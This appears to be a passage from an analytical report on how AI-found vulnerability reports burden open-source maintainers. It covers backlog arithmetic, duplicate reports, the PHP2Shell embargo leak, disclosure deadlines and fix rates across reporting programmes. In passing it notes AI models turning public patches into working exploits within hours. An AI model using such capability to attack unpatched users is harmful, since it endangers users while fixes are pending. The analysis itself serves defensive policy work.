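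Of the 45 candidates that OSS Scanner sent on 5 November, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, nearly twice the usual share. By 18 November the maintainers had fixed 30 of these 41 problems. That is impressive for a project with one full-time employee, but it took most of the team's attention. The same email contained 23 more bugs that nobody had looked at yet.

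### Duplicates at OpenSSL and Linux

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from getting about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 by August 2026, according to its team's comments in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). The 70 include enquiries, so the number of actual reports is lower, and the team didn't say how many were valid.

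Several people often report the same flaw. OpenSSL received three separate reports of one flaw, on 27 July, 1 August and 16 August, according to its advisory. The security company Aisle reported another OpenSSL flaw on 6 January and wrote the patch that the project used. An Anthropic employee reported that flaw 63 days after Aisle did.

Duplicates cause the most trouble in Linux. In May its founder, Linus Torvalds, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many researchers were running the same AI tools and finding the same flaws. Since the list is private, a researcher can't check whether someone else has already reported a flaw. The kernel developers have responded by sending such reports to public channels.

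When ten reports describe the same flaw, the project needs only one patch, but someone still has to read all ten to find that out. In the backlog calculation, duplicates raise the number of reports and lower the share that need a fix. The totals also overstate the number of problems, since a project that receives 70 reports a month may have only 20 or 30 different ones to fix.

Some projects have kept up. wolfSSL, the company that develops the wolfSSL encryption library, says it fixes a reported vulnerability in about 36 hours on average and kept to this during a month of heavy AI reporting. It had long been running AI scanners on its own code, so outsiders had less left to find. The average is the company's own figure, but wolfSSL does have 13 of the roughly 95 CVE records on Anthropic's public list, more than any other project. It also has paid staff and customers who care about security,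 which small projects lack.

The company also sees early signs that new findings in its code are levelling off. If that happened everywhere, maintainers could wait for the surge in reports to pass. But Lbath and colleagues found that the total number of new CVE records was still rising in October.

### Public bug trackers show no flood

Most bug reports don't concern security, and the number of these non-security reports has hardly changed. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026 for *Copilot or Culprit?*. They had two language models each classify the reports, then settled the disagreements by hand.

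The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. In most of the reports involving AI, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. Reports of bugs that AI discovered rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026, which is still only a few per project.

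Liu and colleagues studied public trackers, but most projects ask people to report vulnerabilities privately, which may be why the result seems to contradict curl's experience. Stenberg notes in his slides that curl has seen the surge only in vulnerability reports, not in ordinary issues or proposed code changes. The 8.3% is a minimum, because the researchers could count AI only where somebody mentioned or suspected it.

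Maintainers replied to fewer than one in five reports of bugs that AI had discovered. Of the 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments. Maintainers can keep up by ignoring reports of theoretical bugs that no user has encountered, but if they also ignore security reports, they will eventually miss a serious one.

Afroz and colleagues studied 294 widely used projects and found that they received more proposed code changes in 2025 but accepted a smaller share. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the earlier trend. AI may therefore leave maintainers less time for security reports, even if few of those reports come from AI.

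### How much of the load comes from restricted models

Showing that maintainers are overloaded isn't enough to make the case against restriction. If most reports come from models that anyone can use, changing who has access to Mythos won't clear the backlog.

The better reports began reaching curl in about March 2026, a month before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company access to Mythos. The known findings from Anthropic's programmes are the five in the May report, the high-severity flaw in September and the 45 in November. At one report a day, curl would have received more than 200 others between March and early November, excluding July. So Anthropic's programmes account for perhaps a fifth of the total. The share could be higher if Glasswing partners sent reports without saying how they found the flaws, or lower if OSS Scanner runs on a public model.

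Stenberg thinks someone else would have found the 45 bugs anyway, since many people now have good tools. If that's right, a report from a restricted model often replaces a later report from a public one and adds little to the total. Aisle's earlier discovery of the OpenSSL flaw fits this view. Searching is also cheap compared with checking the results. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security, a security software vendor, on an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of business code that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000.

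The surge in CVE records is limited evidence that reports arrive faster than small projects can fix them, because a published record usually means that somebody has dealt with the flaw. The count mostly reflects how many flaws the industry is handling, and it leaves out reports that maintainers never open. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records over ten months, up from 39,638 a year earlier, and the monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026. Among severe bugs whose age is known, those at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, as one would expect if AI were searching old code.

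It's also hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI, let alone to restricted models. Lbath and colleagues found an AI system listed as the finder in only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026. This is a lower bound, because most records don't list any tool. At curl, every report in recent months has involved AI in some way.

Anthropic's own findings had led to 230 CVE records by 2 November. Even if all of these date from 2026, they make up less than half a percent of the increase of about 50,000. Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Google probably contributed many more through flaws in their own products, but their staff have to fix those.

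Restricted models may still burden small projects indirectly. Mosk found that after Glasswing began, outside researchers moved from the members' code to that of other companies. Some may have then moved on to open source. Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says reports changed from junk to real findings in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their programmes. But public models were improving at the same time, and the wide publicity for both programmes may have inspired people without access to try their own tools.

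The mix of reports could be quite different for obscure projects. Strangers looking for credit probably prefer well-known projects, as they do with patches. Anthropic selects projects partly by how much other software depends on them, so it may be the only one sending AI reports to some little-known libraries. Restricted models could then cause most of the backlog for the maintainers of those libraries.

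### What is known about small projects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from famous projects. Liu and colleagues drew their sample from the hundred most popular projects in each of eight programming languages, and excluded any with fewer than 500 issues since 2024. curl, OpenSSL and Linux have security teams and people who write about their work, whereas a maintainer who gives up on a small library usually doesn't publish statistics about it.

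Stenberg's list of overloaded projects includes some less famous ones, such as Vikunja, a to-do application, and libtiff, which reads image files. Stenberg describes the projects as understaffed, underfunded and overworked but gives no numbers for them. The list also includes Firefox, which has paid staff, so being listed is weak evidence that a project is short of money.

Anthropic's dashboard covers many more small projects, but it doesn't break down the totals by project size. In the public list of CVE records, four projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark) account for 44 of the roughly 95 records. The rest are spread over about 40 projects, including little-known libraries such as rabbitmq-c and open62541. Small projects therefore do fix some of what Anthropic sends, but the list doesn't show how many never reply.

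In February 2026, before Mythos, Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and described three of them, in OpenSC, Ghostscript and cgif. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, found no CVE record for any of the three, and two of the fixes apparently hadn't reached a release. Malcolm couldn't tell whether the maintainers thought the flaws unimportant, and they may just as easily have been short of time.

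Without data, an average gives some idea of the load. Between May and November, Anthropic sent about one report a month for each of the 680 projects. A maintainer who has 33 minutes a week for security has under 29 hours a year, enough to handle ten accurate reports that come with a test and a patch. At that average rate, Anthropic alone would send eleven or twelve in that time. Without patches, the maintainer could handle only three or four.

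Small projects may well get fewer reports than average, but reports tend to arrive in batches. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Even after this filtering, there were about 16 reports per project, more than a year's work for our maintainer.

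Reports probably do arrive faster than small projects can fix them when someone has scanned the code thoroughly, although the evidence for this is mostly arithmetic. Most other small projects probably don't have this problem, because nobody is looking at their code. Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects, a tiny part of all open-source software.

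## Whether a known but unfixed flaw puts users at more risk

The 4,458 unpatched findings on Anthropic's dashboard are mistakes that were already in the code, some for many years. Reporting a flaw leaves users worse off only if it makes an attack more likely than it was before anyone noticed the flaw.

Attackers can learn of a reported flaw in three ways. Someone who knows about the report can leak it. Whoever reported the flaw can publish it when a deadline runs out, even if it hasn't been fixed. Or the maintainer can release a fix, which attackers then study to find the flaw before most users have installed the update.

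The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about the flaw. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 2% when only the reporter and a lone maintainer know, but 63% when a hundred people do. Small projects are therefore fairly safe from leaks, unless somebody steals the reports from the sender. A company that holds reports of thousands of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for spies.

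Deadlines are probably a bigger problem for small projects. At least 60% of the reports that Anthropic sent before 22 May had no known patch by November, long after the usual 90-day deadline. If Anthropic published all of these reports on schedule, attackers would get descriptions of more than 900 flaws they might still be able to exploit. Publication also helps users, who can switch off the affected feature or change to another library. But the web shop owner in the earlier example has never heard of nghttp2 and wouldn't notice the warning.

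Publishing a fix creates a danger for every project, because attackers can use it to build an exploit before users update. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Mythos Preview turned public patches for browser engines into working exploits within hours, and GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public at the time. Fixes take much longer to reach users' machines. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the fix after 27 days if the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days if people had to install it themselves.

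Leaving a flaw undiscovered avoids the risks of a known but unfixed flaw, but only as long as attackers don't find it either. An earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that attacks on flaws unknown to defenders went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The danger of reporting a flaw that goes unfixed depends largely on rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw independently. Users were safer before the report if attackers would never have found the flaw. But if attackers were about to find it anyway, the report added almost no risk and gave the maintainer a chance to fix it in time.

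An older estimate puts the yearly chance of rediscovery at about 5.7% for privately held flaws, which somebody has found without telling the software's maker. If the yearly chance is *a*, the chance within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *a*)^(*t*/365). The table compares the old estimate with two hypothetical faster rates.

| Rate of rediscovery | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Share of users who must protect themselves |
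|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% in a year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 97% |
| Half in a year | 2.6% | 5.5% | 16% | 72% |
| Half in six weeks | 21% | 39% | 77% | 17% |

The last column is for a flaw that nobody fixes for a year. At the old rate of rediscovery, attackers would know about a secret flaw for an average of 3% of that year. If the sender publishes the flaw, attackers know about it all year, so publication reduces exposure only if more than 97% of users protect themselves. When half of all flaws are found again within six weeks, attackers know about a secret flaw for an average of 83% of the year, and publication reduces exposure if more than 17% of users protect themselves.

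This calculation is too favourable to publication. It assumes that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, though many are researchers who would report it. It also assumes that one attacker who secretly knows about a flaw does as much damage as all attackers would after publication.

At the old rate, a maintainer who took 90 days instead of 30 to fix a flaw added only about one percentage point to the chance that somebody else would find it, so long embargoes added little risk. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI-assisted searching. Duplicate reports like those at OpenSSL have become common, but we can't work out a rate from them because they leave out flaws that only one person has found.

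The duplicates also come mostly from well-known projects that many people search. If ten people each have a 20% chance of finding a flaw, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. A small library may have one person searching it, or nobody, so its flaws could stay secret for much longer. But AI lets attackers search thousands of obscure libraries with little effort, and they may prefer code that no defender has checked.

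A flaw that only a restricted model can find should be harder to rediscover while the restriction lasts. If that model is four to eight months ahead of open-weight ones, a 90-day embargo that begins soon after its launch will end before most attackers have an equally good tool. A maintainer can therefore leave such a flaw unfixed for a few months at less risk than one found by a public model. Critics of restriction tend to miss this advantage. Once open-weight models catch up, the risk rises even if nobody has leaked anything.

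### Three reports of one PHP flaw

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two related critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. After a request failed at the wrong moment, PHP could keep using damaged or outdated data in memory, which under the right conditions could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of the people who work on the language, gives the history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

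In 2024, a developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while repairing something an outside audit had found. The security team considered several fixes, but each would have broken existing programs, made other attacks possible or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation now calls a "structural failure". Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the problem back to a 2020 bug report that seemed harmless at the time.

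Three organisations reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. Wiz, another security company, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

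The discoveries may not have been completely independent, since Calif was working at OpenAI's invitation and could have used similar tools. Earlier searches had missed the flaw or failed to show that it was dangerous. Calif says that AI labs had already audited PHP extensively, and the foundation had scanned it with Mythos earlier in the year. Calif made progress within days by asking questions based on a similar PHP flaw from 2004. A flaw can evidently survive many searches and then be found several times in quick succession, so a constant yearly rate may describe rediscovery poorly.

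A hint can make a flaw much easier to rediscover. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same flaw that night with a leading AI model and a basic instruction. If so, a leak can be dangerous even without technical details, because people learn which program is worth searching.

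Nearly 100 vendors were preparing for PHP to release a fix on 22 October. Two days earlier, the CVE numbers began to circulate online, and the PHP project moved the release forward by a day. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, which helped others work on exploits even after Calif deleted it. Chainguard then published corrected packages more than six hours before the official release, so attackers could study the compiled fix while most users were still waiting for it.

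Lorenc says that other security companies had by then confirmed real attacks. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, replied that they had seen only people probing and attempting attacks. Barnes agrees with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. Either way, the embargo worked for about ten weeks and failed in its last days, after many people had learned of the flaw.

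### Attacks after the PHP fix

Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws in large numbers but had little success in the first week. Amazon traced attempts back to 17 October, four days before the release (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Those attempts could have come from a leak, from attackers who had found the flaw themselves or from researchers testing it.

By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Two security companies that had linked successful attacks to the flaws withdrew their claims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the first clear successes, 35 break-ins to decoy servers that a researcher had configured to make the attack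 easier. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on the company's own decoys by 28 October, two of which worked.

The main obstacle to exploiting the flaw was a standard protection that randomises where a program keeps its code and data in memory. It makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. VulnCheck developed a way around it, and the head of Trail of Bits said his firm had an unreleased exploit that worked on ordinary servers. Attackers with similar skills may also have exploits they haven't disclosed.

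A day after the release, about 41 million publicly accessible PHP services were running affected versions, and only about one million had the fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. Chainguard's six hours were therefore a small part of the total exposure. The response also disrupted services, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline and Japanese banks went offline too.

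Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that the foundation left another flaw for a routine release because it required a very unlikely combination of settings. What appears to be the same flaw became public two days after the October patches and was still unfixed four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The release of 19 November fixed seven critical flaws, and one of its patches completed an October fix that had not fully worked (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% also failed to remove the flaw entirely.

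The case partly supports both sides. PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, and the earliest attack attempts in these accounts came only after the reports of August 2026. Those reports, and the leaks that followed, probably attracted attackers. But three organisations had found the flaw, so it would probably not have stayed secret for long even if none of them had reported it to PHP.

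### How long to keep a report secret

The usual 90-day embargo dates from a time when few people could find the same flaw. Several organisations have shortened it, and some no longer keep certain flaws secret.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* introduces shorter disclosure periods for reports sent from 1 January 2027. GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, cut its period from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported from 1 August 2026. CPANSec, the security group for the main collection of Perl modules, had already decided in April to cut its period from 28 days to 14. The table shows how much security work a maintainer could do in each period at 33 minutes a week.

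| Rule | Time before publication | Hours available | Works for a volunteer who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice, and Anthropic's until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 7.1 | can find time for a fix within three months |
| Anthropic from 2027, critical and high | 30 days | 2.4 | can put the fix ahead of other work, or asks for more time |
| Anthropic from 2027, all others | 45 days | 3.5 | has a free day in the next six weeks |
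| GNOME | 30 days | 2.4 | can fix the flaw in the first month |
| CPANSec | 14 days, adjustable | 1.1 | reads email often and can ask for an extension |
| Linux, for bugs found with AI | None | None | has colleagues who can help quickly |
| curl, for low and medium severity | None | None | would rather work in public than keep secrets |

In the earlier backlog example, a real vulnerability takes three hours if the report includes a test and a good patch, and eight if it doesn't. With 90 days, this maintainer could fix two flaws from complete reports but couldn't quite finish one from a bare report. With 30 days, even a complete report would take slightly too long. A volunteer can meet a short deadline by giving up a weekend, but only if they have one free at the right time.

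Anthropic's policy gives maintainers the least time to fix the most serious flaws. That makes sense if attackers are likely to find them too, but serious flaws aren't necessarily quicker to fix. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which would be just enough for the complete report. Anthropic can also change a deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex. PHP would have needed that exception. Its fix took 71 days even with several people working on it full time, and the normal period plus the extension would have ended on 24 September, almost four weeks before the release.

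Under this policy, maintainers who respond can get more time to fix a flaw. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, so someone who downgrades a finding from high to medium gets 45 days instead of 30. This could happen often, because Claude's severity ratings have been much higher than maintainers'. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes when the normal period ends. A flaw in an abandoned library is therefore published without a fix, though publication may prompt a Linux distribution to write one.

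If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. Once a patch is out, it generally waits 30 days before giving full technical details, so that users have time to update. In the study of 8.4 million machines, about half would still have been vulnerable at that point.

Anthropic also tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. For a volunteer, this may matter more than the length of the deadline. A maintainer who receives 20 reports at once, each with a 90-day deadline, will miss most of the deadlines, whereas one report every two months with a 45-day deadline is manageable. But nobody is fixing the findings Anthropic holds back in the meantime, and someone else is just as likely to rediscover them as if the maintainer had already received them.

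#### The argument over GNOME's deadline

GNOME's change led to an argument on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Pipping (2026) hoped that other projects wouldn't copy the change. He objected that several reports sometimes arrive at nearly the same time, and that a period that works for GNOME may not work for everyone.

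Coopersmith (2026), replying under the same title, explained that GNOME meant maintainers fix very few flaws between day 31 and day 90, so most flaws that aren't fixed in the first month become public unfixed anyway. GNOME wasn't claiming that maintainers fix most flaws within 30 days. Coopersmith also noted that anyone can get the same reports by asking an AI model.

GNOME's experience is a good reason to doubt that the extra 60 days lead to many more fixes. But if nobody else finds the flaw, keeping it secret for those 60 days protects users even when the maintainer does nothing. Coopersmith's argument about AI therefore matters more than the one about fixing habits. Pipping's objection is strongest for a volunteer who receives five reports in one week, because GNOME's data mostly cover what its maintainers did before such batches were common.

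GNOME's security team has also stopped forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some. Pipping called this filter "a bit" too dogmatic. The filter spares those maintainers some unwanted text, but they may miss a real flaw. The team is itself short of volunteers. Michael Catanzaro, who had handled this work for six years, announced that he would step down in November and was looking for a successor.

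#### Public from the start

CPANSec considers it unfair to publish a flaw at once when the maintainer works on the code in their spare time, but also unfair to keep users waiting for a warning when attackers may already know about the flaw. Its 14-day period is a compromise, and maintainers can ask for more time. CPANSec also offers them test scripts and suggested patches. Some Perl authors have complained about the change. An author who goes on holiday for two weeks could miss the whole period, and if nobody answers, CPANSec may post the problem on the module's public tracker.

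Linux developers ask people to treat any bug found with AI as already public, because they reason that if one person's AI tool found it, anyone's can. That is plausible for a simple mistake that most models notice, but the PHP flaw shows that it isn't true of everything AI finds. It is even less convincing for a flaw that took a restricted model many attempts to find. A sender could test this by checking how often a public model finds the same flaw without a hint. If it does so in most attempts, keeping the flaw secret has little value.

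Linux also has many developers who can respond quickly to a public report. A library with one maintainer doesn't, so the same rule could leave its users exposed for months.

curl's rule is more limited, because the team still keeps high and critical flaws secret. The maintainers also chose it for their own project, whereas an outside sender's deadline applies to people who never agreed to it. Working in public can save a volunteer time. Other people can see that somebody has already reported a flaw, and anyone can write the fix. There is also no date by which the maintainer has to finish. The cost is that attackers can read the same page, so the rule depends on the team recognising the serious flaws before they become public.

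### Attacks haven't become faster

If known flaws were becoming more dangerous, we might expect attacks to follow publication more quickly. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The PHP flaws were at the upper end of this range. Their records were published on 21 October, and CISA listed them on 26 October.

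In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025.

According to the security company Mandiant, the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. A few attacks that began long before a patch can pull this average down, but they would hardly affect a median. Most of the fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

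The stable CISA figures may mean that defenders are keeping up. The number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and a larger share were severe, yet attacks did not come sooner. The flat number of exploited flaws in Glasswing members' products fits this view. But the median time to attack covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it could stay the same even if the number of attacks doubled.

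Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or the catalogue may not capture what they do with it. Investigators have documented attackers using AI agents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. Attacks on undisclosed flaws can also stay hidden for a long time, and if the older average of 312 days still holds, many that began in the summer of 2026 won't become visible until well into 2027. Attacks through obscure libraries may be especially hard to see, because a victim may know which product failed without knowing which component was at fault.

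Lbath and colleagues think the records can't yet distinguish between these explanations, but one of their figures offers some evidence about secret reports. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these exploited flaws on or before the day of the CVE record, so attackers already knew about them. This share should have risen if attackers had begun to rediscover secret flaws much more often, but it shows no trend. Until the summer of 2026, then, a secret report of an unfixed flaw probably added little risk for most users. But the data cover only CVE records published up to mid-July, and GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits, appeared in August.

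## Which ways of reporting get flaws fixed

Programmes that look for flaws in other people's software vary widely in how many of their reports get fixed, from hardly any to nearly all. Lbath and colleagues compared several of these programmes and grouped them by how the reports reach the people who can fix the code. Some rely on fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash.

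OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, continuously fuzzes the open-source projects that have joined it. It sends the maintainers each crash with the input that caused it, and later checks whether their fix worked. syzbot, also from Google, fuzzes the Linux kernel and emails reports to the kernel's developers.

Project Zero is a team of Google researchers who look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Big Sleep is a Google AI agent that does similar work. FuzzingBrain is an AI system that writes fuzzing tests. It came fourth in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its developers then used it on other open-source projects. XBOW is a commercial AI agent that tests websites and reports flaws to their owners through HackerOne.

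A curated report is one that the sender has checked and chosen for a particular project.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the project's own testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | 90 days after each report |
| Project Zero | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% | February 2022, for reports from 2019 to 2021 |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
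| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
| syzbot | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | 90 days after each report |
| Anthropic, after a security firm's review | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |
| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |

Anthropic's own dashboard counts nine more reports as direct, which doesn't change the percentages.

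A high share of reports fixed doesn't necessarily mean many fixes. Big Sleep's 94% comes to 82 fixes, while Anthropic's two routes have led to 629. If a maintainer can fix ten flaws a year, a sender who reports ten can reach 100%, but one who reports forty can't get above 25%. The code may end up equally safe in both cases, or it could be safer with forty reports if the maintainer can quickly pick out the ten worst flaws. But the maintainer then has to look at thirty more reports, and the sender holds details of thirty unfixed flaws.

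### Who gets the reports and how long they have

Project Zero sent most of its reports to large companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which have paid security teams. Its 93% fix rate is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws a volunteer could fix. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count crashes of all kinds, including many that no attacker could exploit.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are the fairest comparison in the table, because both send automatic reports and both fix rates cover the first 90 days. OSS-Fuzz's rate may be higher (71% against 26%) partly because its projects chose to join. Kernel bugs can also be harder to fix than bugs in a small library, and syzbot can't always supply an input that reproduces the crash.

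False reports aren't the main reason for XBOW's low share. Its staff reviewed the reports before sending them, and of the 886 that recipients had closed, the recipients judged 72% genuine. That is about 638 reports, roughly five times the number of fixes. Some of these probably repeated flaws the companies already knew about, and others were too recent for a fix by June 2025.

FuzzingBrain's 58% probably understates how well its reports did. According to FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, its developers sent more than 40 of the 62 reports in January 2026, so maintainers had had most of them for only a few weeks at the February count. The developers call this a "bulk submission", but Lbath and colleagues count the reports as curated. Moving FuzzingBrain to the bulk group would widen that group's range to 5% to 58% and make the two kinds of reporting look less different.

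FuzzingBrain's results also varied a lot between projects. Nine projects, including the printing system CUPS and two Apache projects, had fixed all 28 flaws FuzzingBrain lists for them. BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had fixed none of its five. The sender and the method were the same, so much of the difference probably came from the recipients or from how hard the flaws were to fix.

### Anthropic's 25% and 5%

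An outside check seems to make a fix five times as likely, judging by Anthropic's two routes for reporting flaws. For firm-reviewed reports, one of six security firms reproduces the finding, judges its severity and writes the report.

False alarms can't explain much of the gap. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and the direct reports came from the same models. Even if only half of the direct reports described real bugs, maintainers would have fixed only about 10% of those bugs.

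The direct reports may also be newer. Suppose maintainers are equally likely to fix any open report on any given day. The reports with 25% fixed would then have to be

ln(1 − 0.25) / ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 5.6

times as old, on average, as those with 5% fixed. If Anthropic sent all the direct reports at a steady rate after 22 May, their average age on 2 November was 82 days. The firm-reviewed reports would have to average about 460 days, but Anthropic counts only findings from the past year.

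Age could still explain a good part of the gap. If the firm-reviewed reports averaged 180 days old, then under the same assumption maintainers would have fixed about 12% of the direct ones, which would account for 13 of the 20 percentage points. But the direct reports may not be newer. Of the ten newest entries in Anthropic's ledger, nine already had a security firm's severity rating, although ten entries from two days are a very small sample.

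Severity probably matters too. Anthropic prioritizes high and critical findings when choosing what the firms review, so the direct reports are likely to be less serious. A maintainer with little time has good reason to leave them for later.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic for unchecked findings, and they are presumably more willing than most to deal with them. curl, which had signed up for OSS Scanner, fixed 30 of the 45 candidates it received within 13 days. If other maintainers who volunteered for direct reports fix nearly as large a share, the share fixed among those who didn't ask must be even lower than 5%.

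An outside check probably helps, but by much less than a factor of five. Anthropic could measure the effect by taking findings of similar severity from the same projects, randomly choosing which ones go through a firm, and comparing the share of each group fixed after 90 days.

### 99 reports for six projects

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, were more selective in the MDASH pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe. MDASH is Microsoft's system for finding flaws. The pilot's 99 reports covered at most one in twenty of the raw findings.

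A Microsoft model first scanned for flaws, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them. The reports went to AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. But only 14 of the fixes had been released, and the other 41 don't protect users until they are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only once the fix is released. By that measure, 14% of the pilot's flaws were patched, compared with 25% for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports. The pilot's reports may be much newer than Anthropic's, and most of the unreleased fixes may be waiting for the next version.

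The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. That is about an hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked both days. Microsoft paid for this time, which a maintainer would otherwise have spent. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, and that the verified suggestions made the work much faster. A maintainer with 33 minutes a week for security would need one or two weeks for that reading alone.

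All six projects had received support from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and people download their software more than 20 billion times a month. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether the same approach would work for an obscure library whose maintainer rarely answers email. A Netty maintainer said even with good reports, fixes depend on maintainers' limited time.

Microsoft also used MDASH on Linux, so its results can be roughly compared with syzbot's. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 merged fixes for Microsoft's 59 reports, or 64%, compared with 26% for syzbot after 90 days. But the Microsoft researchers had found more serious flaws than a typical crash, and demonstrated eight attacks in which an ordinary user takes full control of the machine. They also sent far fewer reports than syzbot, which had sent more than 8,000. Kernel developers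 may fix a much smaller share if every company with a good model sends them 59.

### What makes a report easier to act on

The best bug reporters check more than whether a program crashes. Before reporting a crash, FuzzingBrain's developers check that their test is correct, uses the target function properly, starts from a realistic entry point, and doesn't bypass a protection that a real attacker would face. These checks remove crashes that no real program could trigger. The developers say their false-positive rate is below 5%, but maintainers had confirmed only 43 of the 62 reports, though some of the others may still have been waiting for a reply. They had fixed 36 of the 43 confirmed flaws, or 84%.

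Among reporting practices, including a reproducible test has the best statistical support. Liu and colleagues studied public bug reports and found that the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to help reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when AI had helped diagnose it. If 25% of reports would otherwise be valid, odds 2.25 times as high would raise that share to about 43%. Using AI to write the report was not associated with higher odds. These results don't prove that tests make reports more likely to be valid, because a bug that someone can reproduce is more likely to be real in the first place.

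AI-written tests need checking as well. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated tests in the study and 5.1% of the other tests. A broken test can be worse than no test if the maintainer spends an evening trying to make it work.

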